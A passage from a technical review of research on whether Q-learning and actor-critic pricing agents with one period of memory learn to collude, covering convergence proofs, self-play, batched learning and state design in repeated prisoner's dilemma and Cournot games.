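Proofs for a single learner with states rule this problem out by assumption. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025), for example, assumes that the learner's exploration visits every combination of state and action infinitely often. Results about speed require more. *Kant-Q* (2026) uses a bound that depends on the covering time, the number of steps within which a learner has at least a 50% chance of trying every action in every state, wherever it starts. For two agents in the prisoner's dilemma, constant exploration guarantees that every combination keeps recurring, but the covering time depends on the policies they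 have learned so far.

### Errors pass from one state to another

A stateless agent that overestimates its future payoff overestimates the value of both actions. With states, the two actions lead to different rows of the table, so an error in one row can favour one action over the other.

Suppose both agents in the example play win-stay, lose-shift. Before scaling, cooperating after CC is worth 30 and defecting is worth 29.2. An agent that defects passes through DC and DD before returning to CC. If it values DD at 31 instead of the correct 30, its estimate for defecting after DC moves from 28 towards 1 + 0.9 × 31 = 28.9. Its estimate for defecting after CC then moves towards 4 + 0.9 × 28.9 = 30.01, which is more than the 30 it expects from cooperating. An error of about 3 percent in the value of a state two steps away is therefore enough to make the agent stop cooperating.

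For a single agent in a fixed environment, such errors shrink toward zero, because each step passes on only a fraction δ of them and new observations correct the rest. With two learners, each change in one agent's policy makes some of the other's estimates wrong again. At δ = 0.9 an error loses only a tenth of its size per step, so a new one may well appear before the last has become small.

### A rival that changes its policy changes the next state too

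A change in a rival's behaviour affects a stateless agent only through its reward. For an agent with memory, the rival's action is also half of the next state, so a change in the rival's policy affects both the reward from an action and the state that follows.

One of the two effects can occur without the other. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ only in what they do after DD. Suppose the rival has been playing win-stay, lose-shift and learns to play grim trigger instead, while both agents are cooperating. The agent's rewards stay at 3 a period and the state stays at CC. But the value of defecting after CC has dropped from 29.2 to 13, because mutual defection would now last forever instead of for one period. The agent can't detect this change while both agents keep cooperating. It would have to defect and see what follows, and by then its rival may have changed again.

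Hartline calls Q-learning misspecified when the state is one round of history, because the rival's strategy depends on its whole Q-table, which the agent does not observe. In state CC, the same rival may cooperate in one period and defect in a later one. Adding last period's actions to the state does not create the fixed environment that Watkins and Dayan's proof requires. Batched learning comes closer by holding both policies fixed while the agents collect data.

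### Convergence would not settle the price

A proof that two Q-learners with one period of memory always converge to an equilibrium would still allow both full collusion and full competition. In the example with δ = 0.9, it would leave three possible equilibria. Two agents that play win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 a period, and two that always defect earn 1. Two that play grim trigger earn 3 without exploration, but with an exploration rate of 0.1 they spend 88 percent of their time in mutual defection. For stateless agents in Xu and Zhao's class of games, the same proof would determine the outcome, because only one equilibrium exists.

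The equilibrium the agents reach can depend on their initial Q-values. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) reports simulations of a game in which cooperating is the better action even in a single round. Nearly all of the 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with one period of memory learned to always cooperate when they began by acting entirely at random. When the initial exploration rate was only 0.02, the policy they learned depended on the initial Q-values, some of which tended to produce win-stay, lose-shift. Initial Q-values probably matter at least as much in the prisoner's dilemma, which is a harder game.

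Longer memory does not remove the ambiguity. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, gives three examples of equilibria between players that remember two periods, and proves that such equilibria persist when both players can learn policies with longer memories. They persist because an agent gains nothing by remembering more periods than its rival does. For the same reason, the three one-period equilibria above also persist, so longer memories can only add equilibria. Computing even one equilibrium can be hard in larger Markov games, but with one period of memory there are only 256 pairs of policies to check.

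### The same policies can have different futures

A process is Markovian if its present condition alone determines the probabilities of what comes next. Meylahn and Schäfer point out that the state and the joint estimates together have this property, but the state and the pair of policies do not. We therefore can't ignore the estimates' exact values and simply write down the probability of moving from each combination of the four states and 256 policy pairs to each other one.

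For example, suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 plays win-stay, lose-shift, and its scaled estimates after CC are 3 for cooperating and 2.92 for defecting. It cooperates, and its rival defects by accident. The agent earns 0 and moves to CD, which is worth 2.8, so its estimate for cooperating moves a tenth of the way from 3 towards 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52. The new estimate is 2.95, so the agent still prefers to cooperate. An agent with estimates of 3 and 2.96 would have the same policy before the accident, but would start to defect after CC once it happened.

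This problem already exists without states. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies stateless agents that choose actions by Boltzmann exploration, so the probability of cooperating depends only on the difference between an agent's two estimates. Several earlier models tracked only these probabilities, which is valid only if the agent updates both estimates every period. Ordinary Q-learners don't, so their later behavior also depends on how high both estimates are.

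The effect on cooperation was large. In one run with a discount factor of 0.8 and estimates that started near zero, the agents seemed to have settled on mutual cooperation, but it collapsed after about two million periods. They then oscillated endlessly, with each agent's estimates lagging behind the other's behaviour. Someone who stopped this run after a million periods could easily have reported convergence to cooperation. Runs that started with estimates near 25, the highest value any action could have, never had such a cooperative phase, even with the same initial probabilities. The earlier models predicted that all these agents would settle near mutual defection within a few hundred periods.

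### Measuring shares of time instead of convergence

Meylahn and Schäfer keep both the learning rate and the exploration rate constant, since a pricing program that has to respond to changing demand can't stop learning. Two such agents with one period of memory never settle permanently on a pair of policies, so Meylahn and Schäfer study the share of time the agents spend in each pair instead of convergence. This share is also closer to what matters for buyers, because the harm from a high price depends on how long it lasts.

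They prove one theorem about this process. For any given payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate, if the learning rate is low enough, the agents return infinitely often to every pair of policies in which each is a best reply to some opponent policy, whatever their starting estimates. These pairs therefore belong to a single recurrent set, and the agents cannot get locked into any one of them.

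The proof relies on exploration, which makes each agent take either action with probability at least ε/2 in every period. Any sequence of K periods of play therefore has a probability of at least (ε/2)<sup>2K</sup>, whatever the agents currently prefer. In some of these sequences, the rival plays exactly as a fixed strategy such as win-stay, lose-shift would, so the agent faces what looks like a fixed environment. Meylahn and Schäfer can then use a bound by Beck and Srikant on the errors of a single Q-learner with a constant learning rate. If K is large enough, the agent has a positive chance of ending the run with every estimate off by less than half the smallest gap between the two actions' true values in any state, and it then ranks the actions correctly in every state. Both agents can do this in the same run, and since the chance is the same in every block of K periods, they will do so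 repeatedly.

The proof avoids most of the obstacles by relying on an extremely unlikely coincidence that eventually happens. It gives little information about how long this takes or how the agents divide their time. It also requires a tiny learning rate. In the example with δ = 0.9 and an exploration rate of 0.1, the bound guarantees the result only for learning rates below about 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, while Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations use rates from 0.1 to 0.2. The theorem may well hold for these rates too, but the proof doesn't cover them.

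Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture, but do not prove, that the shares of time settle at the same values from every starting point. Even if the process visits a pair infinitely often, the shares could drift forever. The proof they suggest needs the strong Feller property, a smoothness condition under which a small change in the current estimates has only a small effect on the probabilities of what follows. They could not establish whether the learning process meets this condition, but they note that random noise in the rewards would probably help.

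### A rule of thumb for when cooperation dominates

To predict the shares, Meylahn and Schäfer reason from stability. Random play constantly pushes the estimates away from their equilibrium values. The agents leave an equilibrium once a push reverses the ranking of the two actions in some state, which is easiest where the gap between them is smallest. So they compare the smallest gap for win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap for always defect, and predict that cooperation dominates if the former is larger. Grim trigger plays no part in the comparison because it does not sustain cooperation when agents explore. Setting the two gaps equal gives a critical discount factor:

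$$\delta^c = \frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\left[2(R-P)-\varepsilon(T+R-P-S)\right]}$$

The rule requires much more than the existence of a cooperative equilibrium. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and no exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium at discount factors of 1/2 and above, but δ<sup>c</sup> is exactly 1, because its smallest gap is narrower than that of always defect at every discount factor below 1. Exploration widens the difference. At δ = 0.9, raising the exploration rate from 0 to 0.1 reduces the gap for win-stay, lose-shift from 0.08 to 0.04, while the gap for always defect stays at 0.10. If mutual cooperation paid 3.5 instead of 3, the critical discount factor at an exploration rate of 0.1 would be about 0.77.

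It is a heuristic because stability depends on the size and frequency of the pushes as well as on the gap. Meylahn and Schäfer leave the pushes out on the grounds that the exploration rate is the same in every equilibrium, but they acknowledge that the estimates may still fluctuate by different amounts. In the example, the gaps of 0.08 and 0.10 are similar, but the accidents needed to close them are not equally likely. With a learning rate of 0.1, two accidental defections by the rival in quick succession are enough to make an agent stop cooperating after CC. To leave constant defection, an agent's estimate for cooperating has to rise from 0.9 to above 1, which happens most quickly if both agents cooperate by accident in the same period four times.

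The rule nevertheless does well in simulations. Meylahn and Schäfer tried 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. For each combination, they ran ten pairs of agents with different initial estimates for 200 million periods. They tracked how often both agents shared one of five policies: the three equilibrium policies, always cooperate, and a policy that cooperates only after mutual defection. On average, the agents did so between 77 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the learning and exploration rates. Grim trigger almost never appeared.

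The measure of success is the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for cooperation and defection. An F1 score combines the share of a rule's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positive cases that it correctly identifies. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The heuristic boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and moving it in either direction lowered the score.

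These figures depend on what counts as cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer also classified the outcomes by the agents' actions instead of their policies. The score was about 0.95 for predicting whether mutual defection took up at least half the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. The cooperation score was lower partly because exploration limits how often even two win-stay, lose-shift players can cooperate, to about 67 percent of periods at an exploration rate of 0.2. When cooperation was measured against what such players would achieve, the score rose to between 0.7 and 0.9. Near the boundary, agents also spent a good deal of time in CD and DC, taking turns exploiting each other. The rule is therefore much better at identifying when agents escape from constant defection than when they mostly cooperate.

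The tests also cover only agents with fairly high learning and exploration rates. At low rates, runs with different initial estimates still had different time shares after 200 million periods, so Meylahn and Schäfer restricted the main tests to learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1 and discount factors of at most 0.85. When they lowered both rates to 0.025, the score fell to 0.82, and in the worse of the two classes the rule missed more than a third of the cases. The pricing agents of Calvano and colleagues had a discount factor of 0.95 and gradually stopped exploring, so they fall well outside the tested range.

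## Self-play and batched learning: changing the algorithm to obtain a proof

Two other lines of work on agents with one period of memory get sharper results than Meylahn and Schäfer's theorem by changing how the agents learn. In one, both players share one Q-table, and in the other, each agent keeps its policy fixed for long stretches while it learns.

### One table for two players

Bertrand and colleagues study self-play, in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Both players look up their moves in the same table, each with its own last move listed first. If one player has just defected while the other cooperated, the defector uses the row for DC and the cooperator uses the row for CD. Only the first player's experience updates the table.

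Sharing a table reduces the number of estimates from sixteen to eight. It also guarantees that the agents' estimates are identical, which Banchio and Mantegazza had to assume.

Without exploration, the problem shrinks further. Two players who have just defected together read the same row, so they take the same action and end up in either CC or DD, where they again read the same row. They never reach CD or DC, so only four estimates matter, and the updates are deterministic.

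Bertrand and colleagues prove that two such players, starting from mutual defection with a table that says "always defect", will learn win-stay, lose-shift if the starting estimates satisfy

$$\frac{P}{1-\delta} < Q(DD,C) < \frac{P+\delta R}{1-\delta^2} < Q(CC,C) < \frac{R}{1-\delta}, \qquad Q(DD,D) < Q(CC,C)$$

Their simulations use the investment game with g = 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.6. Mutual cooperation then pays 3.6, mutual defection 2, defecting alone 3.8 and cooperating alone 1.8. The three bounds in the condition are 5, 6.5 and 9. The table below follows one set of starting estimates that meets the condition, with a learning rate of 0.1:

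| After period | DD: C / D | CC: C / D | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 / 7.00 | 8.00 / 8.50 | Always defect |
| 17 | 6.00 / 5.999 | 8.00 / 8.50 | Lose-shift |
| 21 | 6.50 / 5.999 | 8.00 / 7.99 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| Long run | 6.69 / 5.999 | 9.00 / 7.99 | Win-stay, lose-shift |

At first both players defect, and their estimate for defecting after DD falls towards 5, the value of defecting together forever. After 17 periods it drops below the estimate for cooperating, which is still at its initial value of 6. The players now cooperate after DD but still defect after CC, a policy called lose-shift, so they alternate between DD and CC. Defecting after CC is worth less than the players' estimate, and four periods later that estimate falls below the one for cooperating. From then on the players cooperate.

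The starting values have to be optimistic, but only within limits. If the players valued cooperation after DD at less than 5, they would never try it. If they valued cooperation after CC at much less than 6.5, they could alternate forever.

Bertrand and colleagues suggest obtaining suitable values by first training the agent while both players act completely at random, which resembles Calvano and colleagues' starting point. In the example, this training gives values of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state, which violates two parts of the condition. The players still reach win-stay, lose-shift after nine periods, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

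### A punishment that nobody has tried

Win-stay, lose-shift is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in this game. Bertrand and colleagues therefore regard their result as a stronger form of cooperation than that found among stateless agents, who cannot retaliate. But in the version without exploration, the players don't learn to retaliate. They never visit CD or DC, and their policy is to defect there only because of how the table was initialized.

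The players also never learn what defecting alone would earn. Whenever one defects, so does its copy, so they choose only between payoffs of 3.6 and 2. The payoffs T and S do not appear in the condition on the starting estimates. Win-stay, lose-shift would not be an equilibrium at any discount factor if a lone defector earned 5.3 instead of 3.8, but the players would still reach it in the same 21 periods. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring a discount factor above (T − R)/(R − P), which is 0.125 in the original example, but the argument without exploration does not depend on this requirement.

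An experimenter who forced one of the trained players to defect would see a textbook punishment, even though the prospect of punishment played no part in what the players learned.

### Adding exploration

With exploration, the players sometimes do reach CD and DC. Here ε is the probability of taking the lower-rated action, which is half the exploration rate defined earlier. The second theorem keeps the condition on the starting estimates and requires ε to be small enough for win-stay, lose-shift to remain an equilibrium. It also requires the learning rate α to be at most a constant times log(1/ε)/log(1/η), where η is any tolerated probability of failure. The players then reach either win-stay, lose-shift or lose-shift with probability at least 1 − η, in a number of periods proportional to 1/α.

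This conclusion is weaker than the first theorem's. Lose-shift is not an equilibrium, and two players who use it cooperate only every other period. The theorem also establishes when the players reach such a policy but not how long they keep it.

The proof treats exploration as a small disturbance to the path in the table. One accidental action can change an estimate by at most α(T − S)/(1 − δ), and the probability of more than k accidents in N periods is at most 2<sup>N</sup>(2ε)<sup>k+1</sup>. If the learning rate is low, the players can have many accidents and still follow the same path. The bound on the probability of accidents is very loose. In the example, a single accident could change an estimate by 0.5, enough to close the initial gap after CC, so the argument works only if there are no accidents. For the first 17 periods, the bound then guarantees a positive probability of success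 only if ε is below about four in a million. With ε = 0.01, the actual probability that neither player has an accident in that time is 71 percent.

Simulations show cooperation far outside the range that the bound covers. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 pairs for 2,000 periods at each combination of learning rate and ε, and cooperation became more likely as either was reduced. At ε = 0.2 no pair cooperated. Bertrand and colleagues say this is because win-stay, lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium there, but the formula in their appendix implies that it remains one up to about ε = 0.26. A more likely cause is that the advantage of cooperating has become so small that accidents keep reversing it.

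They also replaced the table with a small neural network (deep Q-learning). The network first trained for 500 iterations against a random opponent and then played itself, while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It too went from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift, but by a different route. It first learned to cooperate in rounds that followed a lone defection, then in rounds that followed DD and CC. It went back to defecting after CD only around iteration 6,000. So the network learned to retaliate, which the theorem without exploration does not show.

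### What a shared table leaves out

Rival firms don't normally share a table. The nearest real case is a market where competitors buy pricing software from the same supplier. Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite research that links shared rental-pricing software in the United States to higher rents during economic recoveries. But even when firms share a supplier, each client's program may learn from its own data.

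Because the players share a table, neither ever tries cooperation alone. When the estimated value of defecting falls far enough, both switch to cooperating at the same time and are rewarded immediately. Two separate learners would usually switch at different times, and the first to cooperate would receive the worst payoff.

Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis but say their proofs currently depend on it. They defend it as a minimal setting for studying how agents come to cooperate, and note that it is a standard way to train game-playing systems. They also cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners moved between several policies but played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. Proving this would require working out how the agents divide their time in the long run, as Xu and Zhao did for stateless agents.

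### Freezing the policies

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, let each agent keep its own table, but restrict when it can change its policy. Their algorithm divides time into long exploration phases, also called batches:

1. During a phase, each agent follows a fixed policy, except that with a small probability it picks an action at random. It updates its Q-values as usual.
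2. At the end of the phase, the agent lists all policies that its estimates rate as optimal, or within a small tolerance of optimal, in every state.
3. If its current policy is on the list, it keeps it. Otherwise it still keeps it with probability λ, called inertia, and with probability 1 − λ it switches to a random policy from the list.
4. It resets its estimates and starts the next phase.

The rival's policy doesn't change during a phase, so the agent faces a Markov decision process and Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies. If the phase is long enough, the agent also visits rare states often enough to learn their values. Because it learns afresh each phase, its old estimates hardly matter, so the odds of the next pair of policies depend only on the current pair. For the prisoner's dilemma with one period of memory, the sixteen-dimensional problem becomes a Markov chain on 256 pairs of policies.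 Meylahn and Janssen confirmed that in the limit of infinitely long batches, a batched Q-learner moves exactly from best reply to best reply.

Inertia prevents the agents from swapping policies forever. Suppose one plays win-stay, lose-shift and the other always defects. Each policy is the best reply to itself, so if both agents updated after every phase, they would swap policies each time. With inertia, one agent will eventually update while the other keeps its policy. Both will then have the same policy and be in equilibrium.

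### Games in which best replies lead somewhere

This procedure can only settle if best replies eventually lead to an equilibrium. A strict best-reply path is a sequence of joint policies in which one agent at a time switches to a best reply that improves its payoff from at least one state. In the best-reply graph, each joint policy is a node and each such switch is an arrow, so an equilibrium is a node with no outgoing arrows. Arslan and Yüksel call a game weakly acyclic if a strict best-reply path leads from every deterministic joint policy to a deterministic equilibrium. The graph may contain cycles, as long as a path leads out of each one. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) roughly describes weakly acyclic games as those where best-reply dynamics "cannot enter inescapable oscillations".

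Teams whose members all receive the same payoff always meet this condition, and so do Markov potential games with finitely many states. For any weakly acyclic game, Arslan and Yüksel prove three results:

- If every phase is longer than some minimum length, the agents are eventually in equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired.
- If the phases grow without limit, this probability converges to 1.
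- If they grow fast enough, the agents settle on one equilibrium for good, with probability 1.

The agents must be able to get from any state to any other, and the exploration rate and the tolerance must be positive but small. The first requirement holds in the prisoner's dilemma with one period of memory because the agents' joint action is the next state.

### Where sixteen policies lead

Competing firms are not a team, so researchers had to check whether their games are weakly acyclic. Koorn (2023), in *Weak acyclicity of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, looked for a potential function for the iterated prisoner's dilemma with one period of memory, but neither of the two candidates worked. Meylahn (2024), in *Quantifying the likelihood of collusion by provably convergent reinforcement learning*, announced a proof based on a different characterisation of weak acyclicity. Meylahn (2025),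 in *Quantifying the likelihood of learning collusive strategy equilibria*, proves convergence for three games with two players, two actions and one period of memory.

The main tool is the individual best-response graph, which has one node per policy instead of one per pair. If best replies are unique, each policy has exactly one arrow, to the best reply against it. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and negligible exploration, the graph is small enough to work out by hand. Tit-for-tat leads to "always cooperate", which leads to "always defect". Win-stay, lose-shift leads to itself, and the only other policy with an arrow to it is its exact opposite, which cooperates only after CD and DC. No other policy leads to grim trigger. Following the arrows from all sixteen policies gives:

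| Final policy | Starting policies that lead there | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 13 | 81% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 13% |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 6% |

Since the only cycles are policies that lead to themselves, two agents can always reach an equilibrium in at most four updates by taking turns to update.

The shares are also the probabilities of reaching each equilibrium if both agents start with random policies, have the same inertia and always identify their best replies correctly. The first time one agent updates alone, its new policy is the best reply to the other's, and all later policies follow from it. Each agent is equally likely to make this update. Two of the three equilibria can sustain cooperation, but the agents reach them less than a fifth of the time.

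Finite phases make collusion even more fragile, because an agent occasionally misjudges its best reply and switches to the wrong policy. If its rival responds before the agent corrects the mistake, the pair can end up in a different equilibrium. Fourteen of the fifteen wrong policies an agent could pick can move a pair away from win-stay, lose-shift, but only three can move it away from constant defection. These counts are only a rough guide, because some mistakes are much more likely than others.

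In self-play, two players with a shared table left constant defection after 17 periods. But two batched learners that start from constant defection stay there, because each correctly finds that defecting is the best reply to a rival that always defects.

### A third price

Meylahn also considered adding an intermediate action to the prisoner's dilemma. With three prices and one period of memory, each agent has 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 policies. Eschenbaum and Meylahn use 101 equilibria, arising at different discount factors, from the three-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market. Of these, 28 end at the competitive price, 48 at the intermediate price and 25 at the monopoly price. Seventy-two are asymmetric, meaning the two firms use different policies, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has no asymmetric equilibria. At the intermediate price, the firms get 70 percent of the extra profit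 they would get from full collusion.

The demand function suggests why so many equilibria settle between the Nash and monopoly prices. If only those two prices are available, undercutting the monopoly price raises a firm's profit by 9 percent for one period. Adding an intermediate price allows a smaller cut, which raises profit by 21 percent. Undercutting the intermediate price raises it by only 2 percent. If the punishment is one period at the Nash price, sustaining the monopoly price requires a discount factor of at least 0.27 with two prices and 0.63 with three. Sustaining the intermediate price requires only 0.07. Adding an intermediate price therefore makes full collusion harder to sustain and partial collusion very easy.

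The number of equilibria of each kind does not show how often agents reach them, as the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Eschenbaum and Meylahn ran the batched algorithm on a five-price version of the market, with 100 runs at each of six discount factors. The average Collusion Index was −0.03 at a discount factor of 0.1, about 0.32 at 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.56 at 0.9. Firms reach an index of 0.32 by charging the first grid price above the Nash price, so that result may reflect the coarse grid more than collusion. The rise to 0.56 is better evidence that patient agents learned to sustain high prices.

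Each run had 300 phases of a million periods, but at a discount factor of 0.95 these phases were still too short, and every run ended at the competitive price. More patient agents need longer phases, so a competitive outcome can also mean that the agents had too little time to learn.

### Phases that nobody coordinates

Arslan and Yüksel's proof also requires all agents to start and end their phases together. They had cooperative systems in mind, where a single designer can set the schedule. Competing firms have no common designer, and if they agreed on a schedule, their programs would no longer be acting independently. Arslan and Yüksel defend the algorithm on the grounds that each agent needs to observe only the state, its own actions and its own payoffs, and need not even know that other agents exist. Earlier methods often required agents to observe each other's actions and compute an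 equilibrium at every step.

*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) relaxes this requirement. Its agents choose their own phases instead of following a common schedule. They also keep a constant learning rate, so they gradually forget what they observed before a rival last changed its policy. With suitable parameters, the agents still reach an equilibrium with high probability in weakly acyclic games, though the phases must be long.

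The reason to apply such an artificial algorithm to pricing is that it lets us calculate the risk of collusion. *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024), also by Meylahn, argues that none of the algorithms shown to collude had a convergence guarantee, and that no theory existed for calculating how likely an algorithm is to collude. For small games, batched learning provides both the guarantee and a way to calculate that likelihood. The resulting probabilities apply to firms that keep their pricing policies unchanged for very long periods while demand and costs stay constant.

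## Actor-critic agents: how the choice of state decides what is learned

Batched learners keep their policies fixed for long phases, so each faces a fixed environment while it learns. In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Clemens Possnig (2024) lets policies change every period, but in ever smaller steps, so rivals' policies eventually become almost fixed. Possnig can therefore work out which equilibria agents with states can learn. Two firms in the same market may be able to learn the competitive equilibrium with one choice of state and be certain not to learn it with another, even if both states have only two values and come from the same price data.

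### An actor and a critic

Each agent chooses from a continuous range, such as any output between zero and some maximum. All agents observe the same state, which has finitely many values, and their actions affect the probabilities of the next state. Each agent's policy is one number per state, so two firms with two states have a joint policy of four numbers, compared with 6,750 estimates for the two Q-learners in the market of Calvano and colleagues.

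Each agent has two parts. The critic estimates how much every action is worth in every state, and the actor moves the policy towards the action that the critic rates best:

$$\rho_{t+1}(s) = \rho_t(s) + \alpha_t\left[\arg\max_{a} Q_{t+1}(s,a) - \rho_t(s) + M_{t+1}\right]$$

Here ρ<sub>t</sub>(s) is the agent's action in state s, α<sub>t</sub> is the step size, and M<sub>t+1</sub> is zero-mean random noise that makes the agent explore. Suppose a firm's policy is to produce 4 units in state A, its critic rates 3.5 units best, and the step size is 0.1. Without noise, the policy for state A becomes 3.95 units. The agent revises its action for every state in every period, including states it is not in.

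The critic estimates what each action would be worth if the rivals kept their current policies forever. If these estimates are accurate, the action with the highest estimate is part of a best response to those policies. The rivals also change their policies, but by less and less over time.

### Steps that shrink

Stochastic approximation, which goes back to Robbins and Monro (1951), describes such a noisy process with a differential equation. Like the learning rates in Watkins and Dayan's theorem, the step sizes must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. For example, the step sizes α<sub>t</sub> = t<sup>−0.6</sup> meet both conditions, falling from 1 at the first step to about 0.00025 at the millionth.

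It helps to measure time by adding up the step sizes instead of counting periods. At the start, one period takes up a whole unit of this time. After a million periods, a unit contains about 4,000 periods, and the noise in 4,000 small steps largely cancels out. The policies therefore follow the solutions of a differential equation more and more closely:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = B(\rho) - \rho$$

B(ρ) lists each agent's best response to the others' current policies. At a rest point, every agent plays its best response, so the rest point is a Nash equilibrium among policies that use this state.

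Banchio and Mantegazza's fluid approximation covers only a fixed stretch of time. If the agents' learning steps shrink over time, the approximation keeps improving, so it also describes where the agents end up. But such agents respond ever more slowly to changes in the market, which is why Meylahn and Schäfer kept their learning rate constant.

### Which equilibria the agents can reach

Possnig proves two theorems about the rest points of this equation:

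- If a rest point is asymptotically stable, meaning that the equation brings the policies back after any small disturbance, the agents converge to it with positive probability.
- If a rest point is linearly unstable, meaning that small disturbances in at least one direction grow, the agents converge to it with probability zero.

To see which theorem applies, one linearises the equation at the rest point and computes the eigenvalues, whose real parts give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. The rest point is stable if all the real parts are negative and unstable if at least one is positive. If the largest is zero, neither theorem applies.

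The proof of the stability theorem first shows that, from any starting policies, the agents have some chance of entering the region from which the equation leads to the stable point, because exploration noise can be large in any single period. It then shows that if they enter when the step sizes are already small, they have a positive probability of never leaving. Near an unstable point, the noise keeps pushing the agents in the direction in which disturbances grow, however close they come.

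"Positive probability" can mean 1 percent or 99 percent, so if a market has several stable equilibria, the theorems do not show which one the agents are most likely to reach. They also do not guarantee that the agents reach an equilibrium at all, because the best-response equation can also have cycles, which the agents may follow forever. Possnig concludes that the folk theorem, which describes the payoffs that patient rational players can sustain in a repeated game, is neither necessary nor sufficient to describe what learning algorithms can earn.

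### Where the difficulty of states went

Q-learners with one period of memory in the prisoner's dilemma have sixteen estimates and eight boundaries where their behaviour jumps. In this model the actions are continuous and payoffs change smoothly, so near a well-behaved equilibrium a small change in a rival's policy changes the best response only slightly. Both theorems concern behaviour near such an equilibrium. Best responses may still jump elsewhere, and the proof handles those jumps with Filippov's method, as Banchio and Mantegazza did.

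The rest of the difficulty has gone into three assumptions:

- Whatever policies the agents use, every state keeps recurring, and not in a fixed rotation.
- Each critic's estimates approach the true values for the rivals' current policies, in all states and for all actions, and do so fast enough compared with the step sizes.
- The policies stay bounded.

In the market studied here, the first assumption holds because prices are partly random. Any price can follow any output, so chance alone moves the agents from one state to the other.

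The assumption about the critics is by far the strongest. Possnig (2023) admits in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, an earlier version of the same paper, that this assumption "sweeps away the issue of non-stationarity". Ordinary Q-learning does not meet it, because a table needs a finite list of actions and old observations of a changing rival can mislead the agent. A better critic might meet it, because the rivals' policies change by only about α<sub>t</sub> per period, so the critic's target slows down. *Learning to Best Reply*, a companion paper (Possnig, 2023), gives conditions under which critics that learn from batches of past observations succeed. These conditions depend on the environment, the batch size and the policies' step size.

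The estimates need not be perfect even in the long run. According to Possnig's *An online Appendix to: Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (2024), a small error that varies smoothly with the policies moves the rest point only slightly, and a stable point stays stable. The agents can then end up in an approximate equilibrium, where each could gain at most a little by deviating. The assumption that policies stay bounded is common in such proofs but often hard to verify.

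Agents with accurate critics cannot keep prices high by mistake, the way Lambin thinks Q-learners do. Spontaneous coupling cannot occur either, because it relies on old estimates of actions that an agent rarely takes. In the Cournot markets that Possnig studies, stateless agents of this kind reach the Nash equilibrium with probability 1. Any collusion among agents with a state must therefore come from the state.

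### When the Nash equilibrium becomes unstable

Suppose the state has two values and both firms produce the Nash output in each. This is an equilibrium whatever the state records, because neither firm can gain from changing its output. Possnig calls the Nash equilibrium statically stable if it is stable for agents without a state, and dynamically stable under a given state if it remains stable when agents can make their output depend on that state. A Nash equilibrium can be statically stable but dynamically unstable.

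Let P<sub>AB</sub> be the probability of moving from A to B, P<sub>BA</sub> the probability of moving back, and P′ the change in each per extra unit of output. Let b be the slope of the stage-game best response, which is the change in a firm's best output when its rival makes one more unit. The Nash equilibrium is dynamically unstable if and only if

$$|b + D| > 1, \qquad D = \frac{\delta\,(P'_{AB}+P'_{BA})}{1-\delta+\delta\,(P_{AB}+P_{BA})}\cdot\frac{u_2}{u_{11}}$$

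D is the state-driven term. Its first factor measures how strongly output affects the movement between states. In the second factor, u<sub>2</sub> is the effect of the rival's output on a firm's profit, and u<sub>11</sub> is the rate at which a firm's own marginal profit changes as it produces more. Without a state, D is zero and only the slope b matters.

In the Cournot market from the first section, two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their joint output. This example adds a random amount with mean zero to the price. The best response to a rival's output of x is 6 − x/2, so b is −1/2. Each firm makes 4 units in equilibrium. An extra unit from the rival lowers the price by 1, which reduces the firm's profit by 4, so u<sub>2</sub> = −4. With u<sub>11</sub> = −2, the second factor of D is 2.

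With linear demand and constant costs, b is always −1/2, so the Nash equilibrium is unstable if D is below −1/2 or above 3/2. If D is above 3/2, the two firms' policies move away from Nash in the same direction. If D is below −1/2, they move in opposite directions, with one firm producing more in A and less in B while the other does the reverse.

### Two ways to turn a price into a state

Agents in this market do not see each other's output. They see the price, which is an imperfect signal because it can be low either by chance or because someone produced more. Suppose a price below 4, its average at the Nash equilibrium, counts as low. Possnig compares two ways of using this signal:

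| | After a low price | After a high price |
|---|---|---|
| Last-price state | Go to A | Go to B |
| Switching state | Switch to the other value | Stay |

The last-price state records nothing from before the last period. If play starts in A, the switching state records whether the number of low prices so far is even or odd.

When the state is the last price, the probability of moving from A to B is the probability of a high price, and the probability of moving from B to A is the probability of a low one. Extra output lowers the first by as much as it raises the second. The two changes cancel, so D is zero and the Nash equilibrium is dynamically stable whenever it is statically stable. The agents can therefore learn it. This result assumes the same cutoff between low and high prices in both states, because otherwise the changes need not cancel.

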